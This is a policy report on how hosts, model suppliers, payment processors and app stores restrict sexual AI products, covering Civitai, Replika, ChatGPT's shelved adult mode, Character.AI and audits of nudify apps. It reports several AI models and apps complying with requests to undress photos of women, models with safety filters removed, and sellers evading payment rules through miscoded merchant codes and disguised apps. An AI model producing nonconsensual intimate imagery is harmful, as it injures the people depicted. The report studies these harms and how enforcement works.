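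In April 2024 GitHub proposed a separate rule for tools, which took effect after a 30-day comment period. The rule, *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, bans projects that are designed for, or "suggest in any way", the use of AI to make nonconsensual intimate imagery or sexual material involving minors. GitHub considers a project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links to other sites. In one public exchange, GitHub told a project's maintainers that it hoped they would keep the code public but expected them to remove links to sites that distribute nonconsensual imagery. DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, had sent its users to one such site, MrDeepFakes, for technical help.

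This approach lets GitHub act without testing each model, but it makes the rule easy to evade because a developer can describe a nudify tool as a clothing editor and leave out any links that reveal its purpose.

GitHub treats software that makes fictional erotica differently from the erotica itself. Its rule on tools does not mention sexual images of invented adults, so programs that make them appear to be allowed. Its current content rule, *Sexually Obscene Content*, bans pornography, including drawings, computer-generated images and text, though it may allow sexual material in artistic or educational contexts. The developer of an erotic image generator could therefore probably share the code but not a gallery of explicit samples.

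Hugging Face is more permissive towards sexual material and bases its rules on consent, as it explained in *Announcing our new Community Policy*. Uploaders can label sexual models "Not For All Audiences" so that other users do not come across them by accident. The policy forbids sexual content used for harassment or made without explicit consent. It therefore allows an erotic model of fictional adults but not a sexual model of a real person who has not consented.

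404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* points out that a model that reproduces a real person's face without being openly sexual is harder to classify, because it makes sexual images only if a user asks for them. The 5,000 models came from Civitai, which banned models of real people in spring 2025 under pressure from its payment processor. Users had saved the files and uploaded them again to Hugging Face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that other copies may remain on people's own computers or circulate privately, where platform bans can't affect them.

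Hugging Face has also failed to enforce its policy in cases where unclear wording was not the problem. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models that plainly broke the policy because they were designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. Some had explicit file names.

A test also found little enforcement on Hugging Face's Spaces, small web apps that run on the platform itself, where the company has the most control. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European investigative group AI Forensics examined popular image-editing Spaces. It uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person and openly asked nine leading models for a topless version. Seven complied. Only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. Nine models is a small sample, but a plain request should be the easiest kind to block.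 A week later, the group published a prototype that automatically detects Spaces capable of undressing people, which suggests that Hugging Face could do such checks itself.

*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, had by then referred the original findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content online.

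Hosts that crack down on other dangers could also restrict lawful erotic chatbots. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models in July with tags indicating that their safety filters had been removed. He was concerned about cyberattacks, and considered the issue more pressing after Nvidia bought Hugging Face. Models that no longer refuse requests are also useful to sellers of erotic role-play, so a general ban on such models would cut off some of those sellers' supply.

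### Renting a model

A company that rents a closed model faces the closest supervision, because its supplier processes every conversation. The main suppliers' terms differ considerably on erotic role-play.

| Supplier | Rule on sexual text about fictional adults |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The usage policy in force from September 2025 bans erotic chats and depictions of sex acts |
| Google | Bans explicit content, with exceptions such as artistic or educational work |
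| OpenAI | Its published rules for model behaviour exclude erotica, with exceptions for creative and other suitable contexts |
| xAI | Its 2025 policy banned pornographic depictions of real people and sexualisation of children, but not fictional erotica in general |

Search Engine Journal's *Google Refreshes Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* reports that Google allows some exceptions to its policy. The exceptions at Google and OpenAI help a novelist more than a companion company, because a chatbot that describes sex with its user is hard to present as literature or education. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised erotica for verified adults in ChatGPT, though the company later postponed it. The promise applied to OpenAI's own app, not to companies that rent its models.

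A companion company can therefore build an affectionate chatbot on any of these models, but it could not openly sell explicit role-play on Anthropic's or Google's. If it does, the supplier can find out from the conversations, without a complaint or an inspection.

The text-adventure game AI Dungeon ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. In 2021 OpenAI's monitoring found that some players were generating sexual scenes involving children, and it told the game's developer, Latitude, to stop them. Latitude hurriedly added a filter, which also blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Players complained about the false alarms and staff reading their private stories. OpenAI had good reason to intervene, but its demand also affected players who had done nothing wrong.

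Suppliers can change a companion even when there is no dispute over sexual content. They regularly retire old models, and a character moved to a new one may write differently or refuse scenes it used to accept. Customers who have talked to the same character for months are likely to notice.

A companion company can instead run an open-weight model on rented servers. It then chooses its own filters and can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it must pay for the computing, handle safety itself and follow its host's terms.

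## How far have intermediaries already changed AI products?

Civitai, a site for sharing mainly open-weight image models, still needed a company to process card payments, and losing that company changed the site a great deal. People also blame payment companies for many other retreats from sexual AI, but the evidence varies by case. A company has an incentive to blame others for a restriction, because users forgive it more easily if someone else forced it on the company. The explanation is more convincing if the company described the demand when it arrived, or relaxed the rule once the pressure eased.

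### Civitai's new rules

Civitai's users share models and can make pictures on the site, paying with its currency, Buzz. According to 404 Media, the vast majority of the site's images were pornographic, and it hosted more than 50,000 models designed to reproduce real people. Civitai therefore offered both lawful pictures of invented adults and ready-made tools for nonconsensual intimate imagery.

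A cloud company was the first supplier to force a change. In December 2023, after 404 Media reported on abuse of Civitai's image generator, Civitai and OctoML, which ran the generator on its servers, tightened their filters, and OctoML then dropped Civitai as a customer. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that Civitai began blocking prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. OctoML proved much easier to replace than payment companies. Within days, Civitai told users that it had a possible replacement and that sexual images could return as soon as the next day.

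In January 2025, payment processors told Civitai to remove all sexual content or lose their service, according to the account Civitai (2025) gave nine months later. Civitai did not remove all of it, but in April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and hypnosis, pictures of guns pointed at people, and fetishes involving urine, vomit or diapers. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai also stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

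When Civitai announced its April rules, it attributed them to scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the public. A month later, in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), it told users that specialist payment processors would not even begin talks without those rules. The ban on hypnosis scenes between invented adults supports this explanation. No American law required it, but Mastercard prohibits images of nonconsensual sexual behaviour, and a cautious processor could easily read that to cover a hypnotised character.

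Civitai lost its card processor despite the April rules. On 20 May it announced that the processor would leave on 23 May, but the processor left a day early without warning. Civitai said that some payment companies treat generative AI sites as high risk if they allow users' sexual content, even when it is legal and moderated. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported the loss independently but took the details from Civitai's announcement. Civitai did not name the processor. It had moved to Paddle, a payment provider for software companies, according to its *Paddle* (2024), but it may have changed provider again before the cut-off.

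### The removal of real people

Two days after announcing the loss of its processor, Civitai banned every model and image of a real person. The ban covered innocent pictures and even fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face. In its *Policy Update* (2025), the company said it needed to finish the removal that week to continue talks with specialist payment partners. It also said it faced stricter laws, namely the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed, and the European Union's AI Act.

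The payment explanation fits the facts better. The Take It Down Act concerns intimate images, so it gave Civitai no reason to delete an ordinary portrait of an actor, and it allowed platforms a year to set up a removal process. The AI Act mainly requires people to label deepfakes. Neither law explains a one-week deadline. The laws may still have mattered indirectly, since a processor considering a new client would have read about them.

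Press coverage probably mattered too. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the series of changes to both the outlet's reporting and payment companies. The outlet has an interest in that claim, but its articles had documented what people did with the models, and a processor checking Civitai would have found those articles quickly. Press coverage, the law and payment companies all put pressure on Civitai to make these changes, and the payment companies determined the timing.

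Civitai's ban is the clearest case of payment pressure addressing a serious harm, because it removed models that people used to make sexual images of women without their consent. But the ban covered much more than that. Civitai could have kept ordinary likenesses of people who consented, but it had no system for checking consent. It said it was working with industry partners on verification standards that might let such models return.

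### What replaced card payments

Civitai promised cryptocurrency payments within days, bank transfers for American customers a week later and new card payments the following month. Card payments took almost five months to return, and then only for part of the business. The company sold annual memberships and large packs of Buzz before it lost card payments, then relied on gift cards and several kinds of cryptocurrency payment. The number of users buying Buzz fell 53 percent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Some may have left because of the new content rules, so the loss of cards may not explain the whole drop. Civitai did not publish its revenue.

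In October 2025 Civitai turned Civitai Green, a filtered view of its site, into a separate service without sexual content. Green had its own version of Buzz, the site's currency, which customers could buy by card through Stripe. The main site kept its adult material and its other ways to pay. But Civitai told users that processors' requirements also affected Blue Buzz, the free currency that people earn by taking part in the site. Users could no longer spend it to make sexual images, even on the main site, which Stripe did not serve.

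Civitai promised at the time that its main site would remain "freedom-first", but six months later, in April 2026, civitai.com became the site without sexual content and the adult material moved to a new address, civitai.red. Tech Tactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* attributes the split largely to mainstream payment processors, which agrees with what Civitai had said about its first split. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* says that, as of mid-2026, the adult site takes only cryptocurrency, though Sogni is a competitor with a commercial reason to stress this.

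Civitai's two sites share the same models. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's own updates, records that since November creators can give a model a different title, description and cover on each site. The downloads, reviews and files stay the same, and Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content. So payment pressure changed which pictures customers see on the main site, but had much less effect on which files people can download.

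In September 2026 Civitai loosened some rules, but only on civitai.red, its adult site. It removed the ban on sexual content in a "mind-altered state", the category that had covered hypnosis since April 2025, while keeping its bans on drugs in sexual content and on non-consent. It also clarified that the incest ban applies to human and humanoid characters. The "mind-altered state" ban remains on the site that accepts card payments, which is good evidence that payment companies had been the reason for it. Civitai kept the incest ban on the adult site too, which suggests that it now wants that ban for its own reasons or hopes to win back a card processor for the site.

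Two other restrictions that Civitai introduced in 2025 had nothing to do with payments, though it would be easy to blame card companies for them. On 24 July it blocked visitors from the United Kingdom because of the Online Safety Act, a British law that requires sites to assess risks and check ages. In its notice, copied in the forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, Civitai objected to biometric age checks and personal liability for staff, and said it could not feasibly comply. A week later one of its suppliers, Stability AI, banned the use of its Stable Diffusion image models for sexually explicit content, and Civitai removed the company's core models from its generator (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025).

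### Tensor.Art

Tensor.Art is a similar site for making images and sharing models. In July 2025 it banned sexual content and content based on real celebrities, and called the limits temporary. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* presents the changes at both sites as part of one campaign by payment companies.

Tensor.Art told users that the controversy over real people on Civitai had reached it through a tool that let people bring over their Civitai models. It disabled the tool at the same time. It also cited "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations", according to 404 Media. If that is accurate, a processor concerned about one site looked for others offering the same files.

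The evidence of payment pressure on Tensor.Art is weaker than for Civitai. Tensor.Art did not publish a demand or name a network, and its phrase "credit card organizations" could mean Visa and Mastercard or the banks and processors that enforce their rules. But the company gave this reason at the time, and it had little to gain by inventing a demand that would make customers worry about its future.

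### Who still takes cards?

Other sellers of sexual AI have kept card payments. Sogni, which hosts open-weight models online, offers more than 50 uncensored models to adults who switch off a filter. Its plans start at $20 a month, and it advertises the same models at the same price whether customers pay by card or cryptocurrency. These details come from Sogni's sales material, which is good evidence of what it offers but not of why its payment processor allows these sales.

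One likely reason is that Sogni chooses the models it runs, while anyone can publish on Civitai. Mastercard places its heaviest duties on sellers that let other people upload content, and Civitai said that open model sharing made even high-risk processors nervous. If this is the reason, processors object less to AI pornography than to unchecked catalogues of models, but two companies are too few to be sure.

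The companion service Candy.ai, which sells explicit chat and pictures of fictional partners, took card subscriptions in 2025. Such a service belongs under merchant code 5967, which covers online adult content, but sellers don't normally publish their code. A customer who sees a Visa logo at the checkout therefore can't tell whether the seller has registered under it, so the fact that a site accepts cards is weak evidence that the networks have approved the product.

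Companion companies have said much less than Civitai about what they changed to keep their payment accounts. They have probably tightened their filters to meet the card rules, but outsiders can't tell how much of that was because of a processor rather than the law or the companies' own judgment.

### Replika

Replika is a companion app made by the American company Luka. In early 2023 an annual subscription cost $69.99 and let customers make their companion a romantic partner, and many used it for erotic roleplay. On 2 February the Italian regulator ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The regulator objected that the app had no real age check and gave sexual replies unsuitable for children, and warned of risks to emotionally fragile people. Within days, customers around the world found that their companions refused sexual conversation and changed the subject.

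Many users reacted as though they had lost a partner. Some described grief, others demanded refunds, and moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. Because Luka had advertised the app with sexual promises, customers also felt that the company had sold them a feature and then taken it away.

The change is usually attributed to the Italian order, and the timing is suggestive, but the order did not require Luka to change the app outside Italy. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that neither the order nor pressure from investors was the reason, and that she wanted to set safety standards for the app. In late March, Luka restored the earlier version for people who had joined before 1 February 2023. That date is a day before the order, which gives her account a little support. But she had an interest in presenting the change as a matter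 of principle, and the threat of a large fine could have hastened a decision Luka was already considering.

Payment companies and app stores probably did not force Luka to remove erotic roleplay in February 2023. Luka restored it for existing customers within two months, while it continued to charge them and its app remained in both Apple's and Google's stores. A payment network or store that had demanded the removal would probably not have accepted the feature's return so soon. Apple's and Google's rules may have discouraged explicit chat in general, but they had done so for years before the removal.

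The Italian case continued after the feature came back, and in 2025 the regulator fined Luka €5 million for data protection violations, including its lack of age checks.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In August 2025 Sam Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. Two months later he promised erotica for verified adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that critics included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) and the investor Mark Cuban, who doubted that OpenAI could keep children out.

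OpenAI planned the feature for December, postponed it to early 2026 and shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times, gives several causes:

- Engineers had trouble training models to write explicit text, because models trained on sexual material also produced bestiality and incest, and filters did not reliably catch it.
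- OpenAI's age-prediction system misclassified about 10 percent of users in internal tests.
- Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, at a time when OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths.
- Some employees doubted that the project served the company's mission.
- Some investors thought that the product would earn too little to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

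The age-check figure is a single error rate that covers both adults mistaken for children, which annoys customers, and children mistaken for adults, which would expose them to pornography. It therefore does not show how many children would have got through. But ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so even a low rate of mistaking children for adults would have affected a great many children.

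There was demand for the product, but the business was small by OpenAI's standards. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* cites a survey in which about one in five American adults said they had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. Companion apps earned $150 million from mobile customers in the first quarter of 2026, or $50 million a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). OpenAI had 50 million consumer subscribers, who would bring in about $1 billion a month at $20 each. The companion figure leaves out sales on websites, where sellers of explicit products do much of their business, but the comparison shows why investors expected only a small gain.

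Other companies' troubles also influenced OpenAI's decision to retreat from erotica. Axios reports that the Grok scandal had alarmed OpenAI's investors. Its article *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* connects the decision with preparations for a stock-market listing, and notes that OpenAI closed its video app Sora and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT in the same few days. OpenAI probably had a general reason for cutting back all three.

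None of this reporting mentions a demand from a payment company. Stripe's rules could have become an obstacle, since OpenAI charges subscribers through it, and Apple's rules could have become one for the iPhone app. But OpenAI could have offered the feature only on its website and looked for a separate processor, and a customer of its size can negotiate terms that Civitai could not. OpenAI's reasons for giving up the feature would have applied even if every bank had agreed to handle the payments.

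### Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk to characters that other users have created. Many of the characters were romantic, but its filters barred explicit sex for adults as well as children. In October 2025 it announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chats with characters from 25 November. In the weeks before the ban, it limited those chats to two hours a day for under-18s.

Families had sued Character.AI over the deaths of teenagers and other harm to children. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from it and other chatbot companies in September, and two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. The company itself cited questions from regulators and concerns about teenagers' use. There is therefore a strong case that lawsuits and regulators were the cause. Apple's rule that romantic companions must carry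 an 18+ rating came a year later, so it can't have been the reason.

On 12 October 2026 the company announced its bankruptcy. It had spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, according to PYMNTS, or about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue was a little over $5.3 million. That is about $1.30 on computing for every dollar of revenue, before staff and legal costs. The company failed while companion apps as a whole were growing fast, with mobile revenue more than 12 times as high as three years earlier.

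App store commissions may have worsened Character.AI's finances. In the extreme case, if all its revenue had come through Apple at a 30 percent commission and the $5.3 million a month was what remained, Apple would have taken about $2.3 million a month, more than the gap between revenue and computing costs. The true figure was probably much lower, because Character.AI also sold subscriptions on its website. The ban on minors may also have reduced its revenue, though teenagers are less likely than adults to pay.

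Forty state attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to attach privacy and safety conditions to the sale of Character.AI's platform. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer.

### Which changes came from payment companies?

Pressure from payment companies does not explain every restriction on sexual AI, though it has been a convenient explanation, especially since Steam removed games under pressure from its processors in July 2025. It does not explain what happened to Replika or ChatGPT's adult mode, either of Character.AI's changes, Civitai's block in Britain or Civitai's loss of Stability AI's models. Where payment companies did force a change, the demands came from processors rather than card networks, as far as anyone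 has shown. Civitai never published an instruction from Visa or Mastercard, and Tensor.Art's reference to card organisations is too vague to identify a particular network.

| Product | Date | Who caused the change | What changed | Evidence for that cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | February 2023 | Luka itself, perhaps hastened by the Italian regulator | Ended erotic roleplay; restored it for earlier users in March | Disputed: the timing suggests the regulator, the founder denied it |
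| Civitai | December 2023 | OctoML, after press reports | Stricter filters; loss of a cloud supplier | Good: the changes followed the reports within days |
| Civitai | April 2025 | Payment processors | Banned incest, hypnosis and some fetishes | Strong: the company's statement, and a later relaxation on the adult site only |
| Civitai | May 2025 | Its card processor | Lost card payments | Strong on the loss; the reason comes from Civitai alone |
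| Civitai | May 2025 | Specialist processors, with new laws and press reports in the background | Removed all real people | Strong: processors set a deadline that the laws did not |
| Tensor.Art | July 2025 | "Credit card organizations" | Banned sexual and celebrity content, calling the limits temporary | Moderate: the company's statement only |
| Civitai | July 2025 | British law | Blocked UK visitors | Strong: the company's notice names the law |
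| Civitai | July 2025 | Stability AI | Withdrew its core models from the generator | Strong: the supplier changed its terms |
| Character.AI | November 2025 | Lawsuits, regulators and proposed laws | Ended open-ended chat for minors | Strong: the company cited regulators, and the suits were public |
| ChatGPT adult mode | March 2026 | Investors, staff, advisers and technical failures | Shelved before release | Strong that these mattered; weak on which mattered most |
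| Civitai | April 2026 | Payment processors | Moved adult content to a separate site | Good: it extended a division that Civitai had blamed on processors |
| Character.AI | October 2026 | Computing costs above revenue | Bankruptcy and sale | Strong on the shortfall; the share due to legal costs and store commissions is unknown |

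## Does refusing service reduce the supply or move it elsewhere?

When Civitai deleted its models of real people in 2025 to keep its talks with payment companies alive, users uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The refusal worked at one company, and much of the supply survived at another. The overall effect depends on three quantities, which a simple formula can combine. The formula is an original illustration, not a finding from the literature:

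Net reduction = share of supply the intermediary reaches × share removed and kept out × (1 − share that reappears elsewhere)

Suppose that one app store accounts for 40 percent of all use of nudify tools. It permanently removes apps that make up 60 percent of the use through that store, but half of the lost use moves to websites. Total use then falls by 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12 percent. Removing every such app would raise the reduction only to 20 percent. If the store still removed 60 percent but only a tenth of the lost use moved elsewhere, the reduction would be about 22 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that a store could enforce its rules perfectly and still leave most use of nudify tools in place.

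This section measures supply by how much tools are used, because a few popular ones may produce most of the images. An app that returns to the same store under a new name counts as a failed removal, and one that reopens as a website counts as displacement. Displacement can exceed 100 percent if a ban draws attention to a product and brings it new users. This may have happened after MrDeepFakes closed in 2025.

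### How many nudify apps do the stores remove?

Most public evidence on the app stores comes from the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog that investigates large technology companies. Its report *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* describes an audit from January 2026. Staff searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the apps they found, then dozens more from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC. They uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and prompted each app to undress them. With face-swapping apps, they tried to put a clothed woman's face on a nude body. They used only free features, so if an app charged for everything, they could look only at its templates.

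Researchers found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could digitally undress a woman. There were 64 different apps in total, since 38 were in both stores. AppMagic, an analytics firm, put their combined lifetime downloads at 705 million and their revenue at $117 million.

Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and warned other developers. Particle.news' *Apple and Google Begin Removing AI 'Nudify' Apps* reports that Apple later restored two after their developers revised them, and that the Tech Transparency Project counted only 24 removals. The group's updated report gives 27. Google removed 31. Allowing for the two restored apps, Apple removed about 55 percent of the apps the group had listed in its store, and Google 56 percent. The group thinks it found only a fraction of the undressing apps in the stores, and a removal rate measured in the week of a news story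 is weak evidence of the rate in an ordinary week.

The download figure is much too high as a measure of abuse. One of the apps, DreamFace, has more than 10 million downloads and is marketed as a tool for talking avatars and lip-sync videos. AppMagic's total includes downloads by people who animated a pet as well as by people who undressed a classmate. The audit also counted apps that would go no further than putting a woman in a bikini. But the testers could have missed apps that hid the feature behind a paywall or an innocent description.

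The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, examined the stores more systematically. Testers typed seven terms into each store from new accounts and tried the top ten results for each term. Of the 46 different apps in Apple's results, 18 could undress women or show them scantily clad, as could 20 of the 49 on Google Play. Three of the Apple searches showed an advertisement for such an app first. Apple's suggested search terms led to nine nudify apps and Google's to two. So the stores were still helping people find apps that both companies forbid.

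Apple removed 15 apps after the April audit, gave the developers of six more 14 days to fix problems and found no violation in the other seven, according to 9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*. Much of the disagreement over what counts as a violation is probably about bikinis. The watchdog considers a bikini picture made from a stranger's photo degrading, while the companion app Kindroid replied that swimwear "is not sexual content under any standard definition."

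The most useful evidence in the April audit concerns apps that stayed in the stores. DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart all produced nudity in January but refused to when the group tested them again, though each would still put the woman in a bikini. Counts of removed apps don't capture this kind of change, which reduces the supply of fake nudes without sending an app's users elsewhere. The pressure that led to it may have come from the stores, journalists or both.

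A different test shows how easily supply can move. By April, Grok's own app refused to undress women in uploaded photos, after Apple threatened to remove it. But Uncensored AI, a smaller developer's app that rented its image generation from Grok's maker, xAI, produced a topless picture on request. Its developer said he had not known that Grok could make such images. He then tightened the settings and changed the app's name.

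| Audit | How the testers searched | Apps found | Lifetime downloads | Lifetime revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Words such as "nudify", plus CNBC's list | 55 on Google Play, 47 in Apple's store | 705 million | $117 million |
| April 2026 | 7 terms, top 10 results | 20 on Google Play, 18 in Apple's store | 483 million | $122 million |
| October 2026 | 14 terms, first 15 results, as a 13-year-old | 135 in total | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

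The table doesn't establish a fall in spring or a sharp rise in autumn, because the Tech Transparency Project changed its search terms each time. Its *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) added broad phrases such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which bring up some of the most popular apps in the world. The apps averaged about 41 million downloads each, so most of the people who downloaded them must have wanted something other than fake nudes.

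By the time of the October audit, both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". Blander search terms still turned up dozens of apps, which installed on the test accounts of an imaginary 13-year-old boy even with parental controls on. Apps that Apple and Google later removed kept working on the test phones. Removal from a store therefore stops new downloads but leaves existing users with a working tool, at least until its operator shuts down the server.

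Sellers also come back. *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that many of the ads came from repeat offenders who were easy to detect. Blocking search terms in an app store doesn't affect customers who arrive through an ad. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). By November, investigators had linked more than 400 apps and websites to the network of disguised apps from which Apple removed 19 (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). An operator with hundreds of products can lose a few and continue selling the rest.

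None of this evidence shows whether there are more or fewer fake nudes of real people than a year ago. Finding out would require an audit that repeated the same searches every month, followed the operators of removed apps to their next products and compared the results with reports from victims.

### Payment pressure on counterfeiters

The best evidence on cutting off payments comes from research on spam. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) examined online shops that sold drugs and counterfeit software. The shops ran as affiliate programmes, which took the payments and supplied the goods, while independent advertisers sent the spam for a commission, typically 40 percent on drugs. Over two years the researchers tried to place 676 orders with 40 programmes. Visa payments went through for 429, and the researchers' card issuers told them which acquiring bank had handled each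 one.

The team's earlier work, published in 2011, found that three acquiring banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam it studied, which made banks a tempting target. A spammer could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but one who lost a bank could also lose weeks of work and hundreds of thousands of dollars that the bank was holding in reserve against disputes.

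In November 2011, brand owners began to test the idea by buying goods from the shops and complaining to the card networks, which traced the acquirer and told it to act. McCoy and colleagues knew which merchant accounts had drawn a complaint. When one of these accounts stopped being used, they checked what happened the next time they ordered from the same programme.

| Next order from the same programme | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
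|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Paid through another bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further order succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints mostly made sellers change banks. The share that stopped selling to the researchers barely rose, from 18 to 21 percent. The two trades differed widely, though. No further order succeeded after 6 of the 16 complaints against software accounts (38 percent), compared with 4 of the 32 against drug accounts (13 percent). Drug sellers were no more likely to disappear after a complaint than without one. These numbers are small, but the sellers' own messages are consistent with them. One software programme announced in late November that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A forum member who had declared that the sun was setting on the trade wrote a week later that all the software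 programmes had closed.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One large software manufacturer pursued every programme and complained again whenever a new account appeared, so even banks that specialised in risky clients decided the programmes were not worth taking on. Drug makers complained less thoroughly, and the drug trade was larger and more profitable. Being forced to change banks still cost the drug sellers money, since some left more than $1 million in reserves at the bank that dropped them.

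The surviving sellers adapted in ways that made them harder to police:

- Some demanded photo ID or a scan of the customer's card to keep out undercover buyers. One advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were then going through.
- Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining manufacturer's products and carried on with other brands.
- Many drug sellers registered under false merchant category codes. Nearly 90 percent of drug payments had the correct code in 2010. By the last two months of the study, close to 70 percent were miscoded, for example as groceries or cosmetics.
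- One software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car-rental agency's account.

A later study, *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016), examined booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee. It found that payment pressure limited what these sellers could do and made it riskier for them to take money.

Nudify sellers resemble the counterfeiters in some respects. They sell something that card rules forbid, many sites share operators, and few banks would knowingly accept the sellers as customers. But they don't face a determined opponent with money. A software company can recognize its own products on sale, but a woman in a fake nude usually can't tell which tool produced it. A card network, a police force or a charity could make test purchases and complain instead, since nudify sites advertise openly and a purchase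 costs a few tens of dollars. It would have to keep doing so for as long as new accounts appeared. A single sweep after a news story would probably just lead the sellers to change banks, as the drug sellers did.

The study also measured sales rather than use, so it would have missed customers who could no longer buy a counterfeit program and downloaded a pirated copy for free instead. This matters a great deal for AI images, because some free models do the same work as the paid sites.

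The comparison with counterfeiters is weak for lawful erotic AI. Banks dropped counterfeiters because no legitimate account was open to them. A seller of adult fiction that loses Stripe can register with a specialist processor under merchant category code 5967, with higher fees and more paperwork but without misrepresenting its business. Refusals would therefore probably move most of these sellers to other processors and close mainly the smallest.

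### After Backpage

Backpage is a useful comparison because it went through both a payment refusal and a complete closure. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the site in July 2015, which made business more expensive and led to deception, but the site kept running for almost three years. Its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in April 2018 and admitted that he and his colleagues had fooled card companies into believing that charges came from other websites, moved money through companies with no visible link to Backpage, and used cryptocurrency processors.

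The FBI seized the site that month. The number of sex advertisements posted each day fell sharply, then recovered to roughly three quarters of its earlier level by August, according to figures The Washington Post's fact-checker reported at the time. By the formula, most of the removed supply reappeared within four months. Advertisements are an imperfect measure, because one person may post many and a new site may copy old ones to look busy. The figures also cannot isolate the effect of the seizure, because Congress had just passed FOSTA, a law that made websites liable for promoting prostitution, and Craigslist had closed its personal ads in response.

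The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that the market that grew back had split among many sites, some of which had moved abroad and adopted more complicated ways of paying. Officials told the auditors that these changes made it harder to gather evidence against traffickers. The FBI had concluded that it was less able to find victims and perpetrators after the seizure of Backpage, which had answered legal requests.

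Sex workers bore much of the harm. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed them for *Erased* (2020), an account of the closure and the new law. About 72 percent of online respondents reported greater economic instability, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Fewer than 100 people took the online survey, and the researchers belonged to a sex workers' collective that opposed the law, so the percentages may not hold for sex workers in general. Both increases are plausible, because people who lose an advertising site also lose a way to screen clients before meeting them.

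AI products could recover faster than sex advertising did, because an image generator works just as well with few users as with many. Sex advertisers need a site that many local customers visit, so after a site closes, advertisers and customers have to gather on another one before the market works again. But sex workers had rent to pay and needed another site at once, whereas someone who used a nudify app on impulse may not bother to look for a replacement.

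### Where customers can go, and at what cost

An app that loses its place in a store can continue as a website, which is the easiest move for its customers. They no longer need to install anything, but they have to find the site without the store's search box and give their card details to an unfamiliar business. Many people manage this, since Indicator found that visits to the leading nudify sites had not fallen by late 2025. Payment refusals don't directly affect free use. When the Tech Transparency Project tested Collart in January, the app gave users up to four free videos a day if they watched advertisements, and advertising income doesn't depend on the user's card.

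Sellers refused by an ordinary processor usually turn to a specialist one. McCoy and colleagues reported that in 2012 a low-risk shop might pay under 2 percent of each sale, while high-risk sellers might pay 10 percent or more plus up to $2 per payment. On a $9.99 subscription, 10 percent plus $2 comes to about $3, which is what Apple takes at its standard commission. Processors also commonly held back 10 percent of revenue for three to six months. With a six-month hold, a chatbot with 1,000 subscribers at that price would have about $6,000 withheld at any time. These figures come from a study of illegal trades, so current rates for lawful adult sellers may well be lower.

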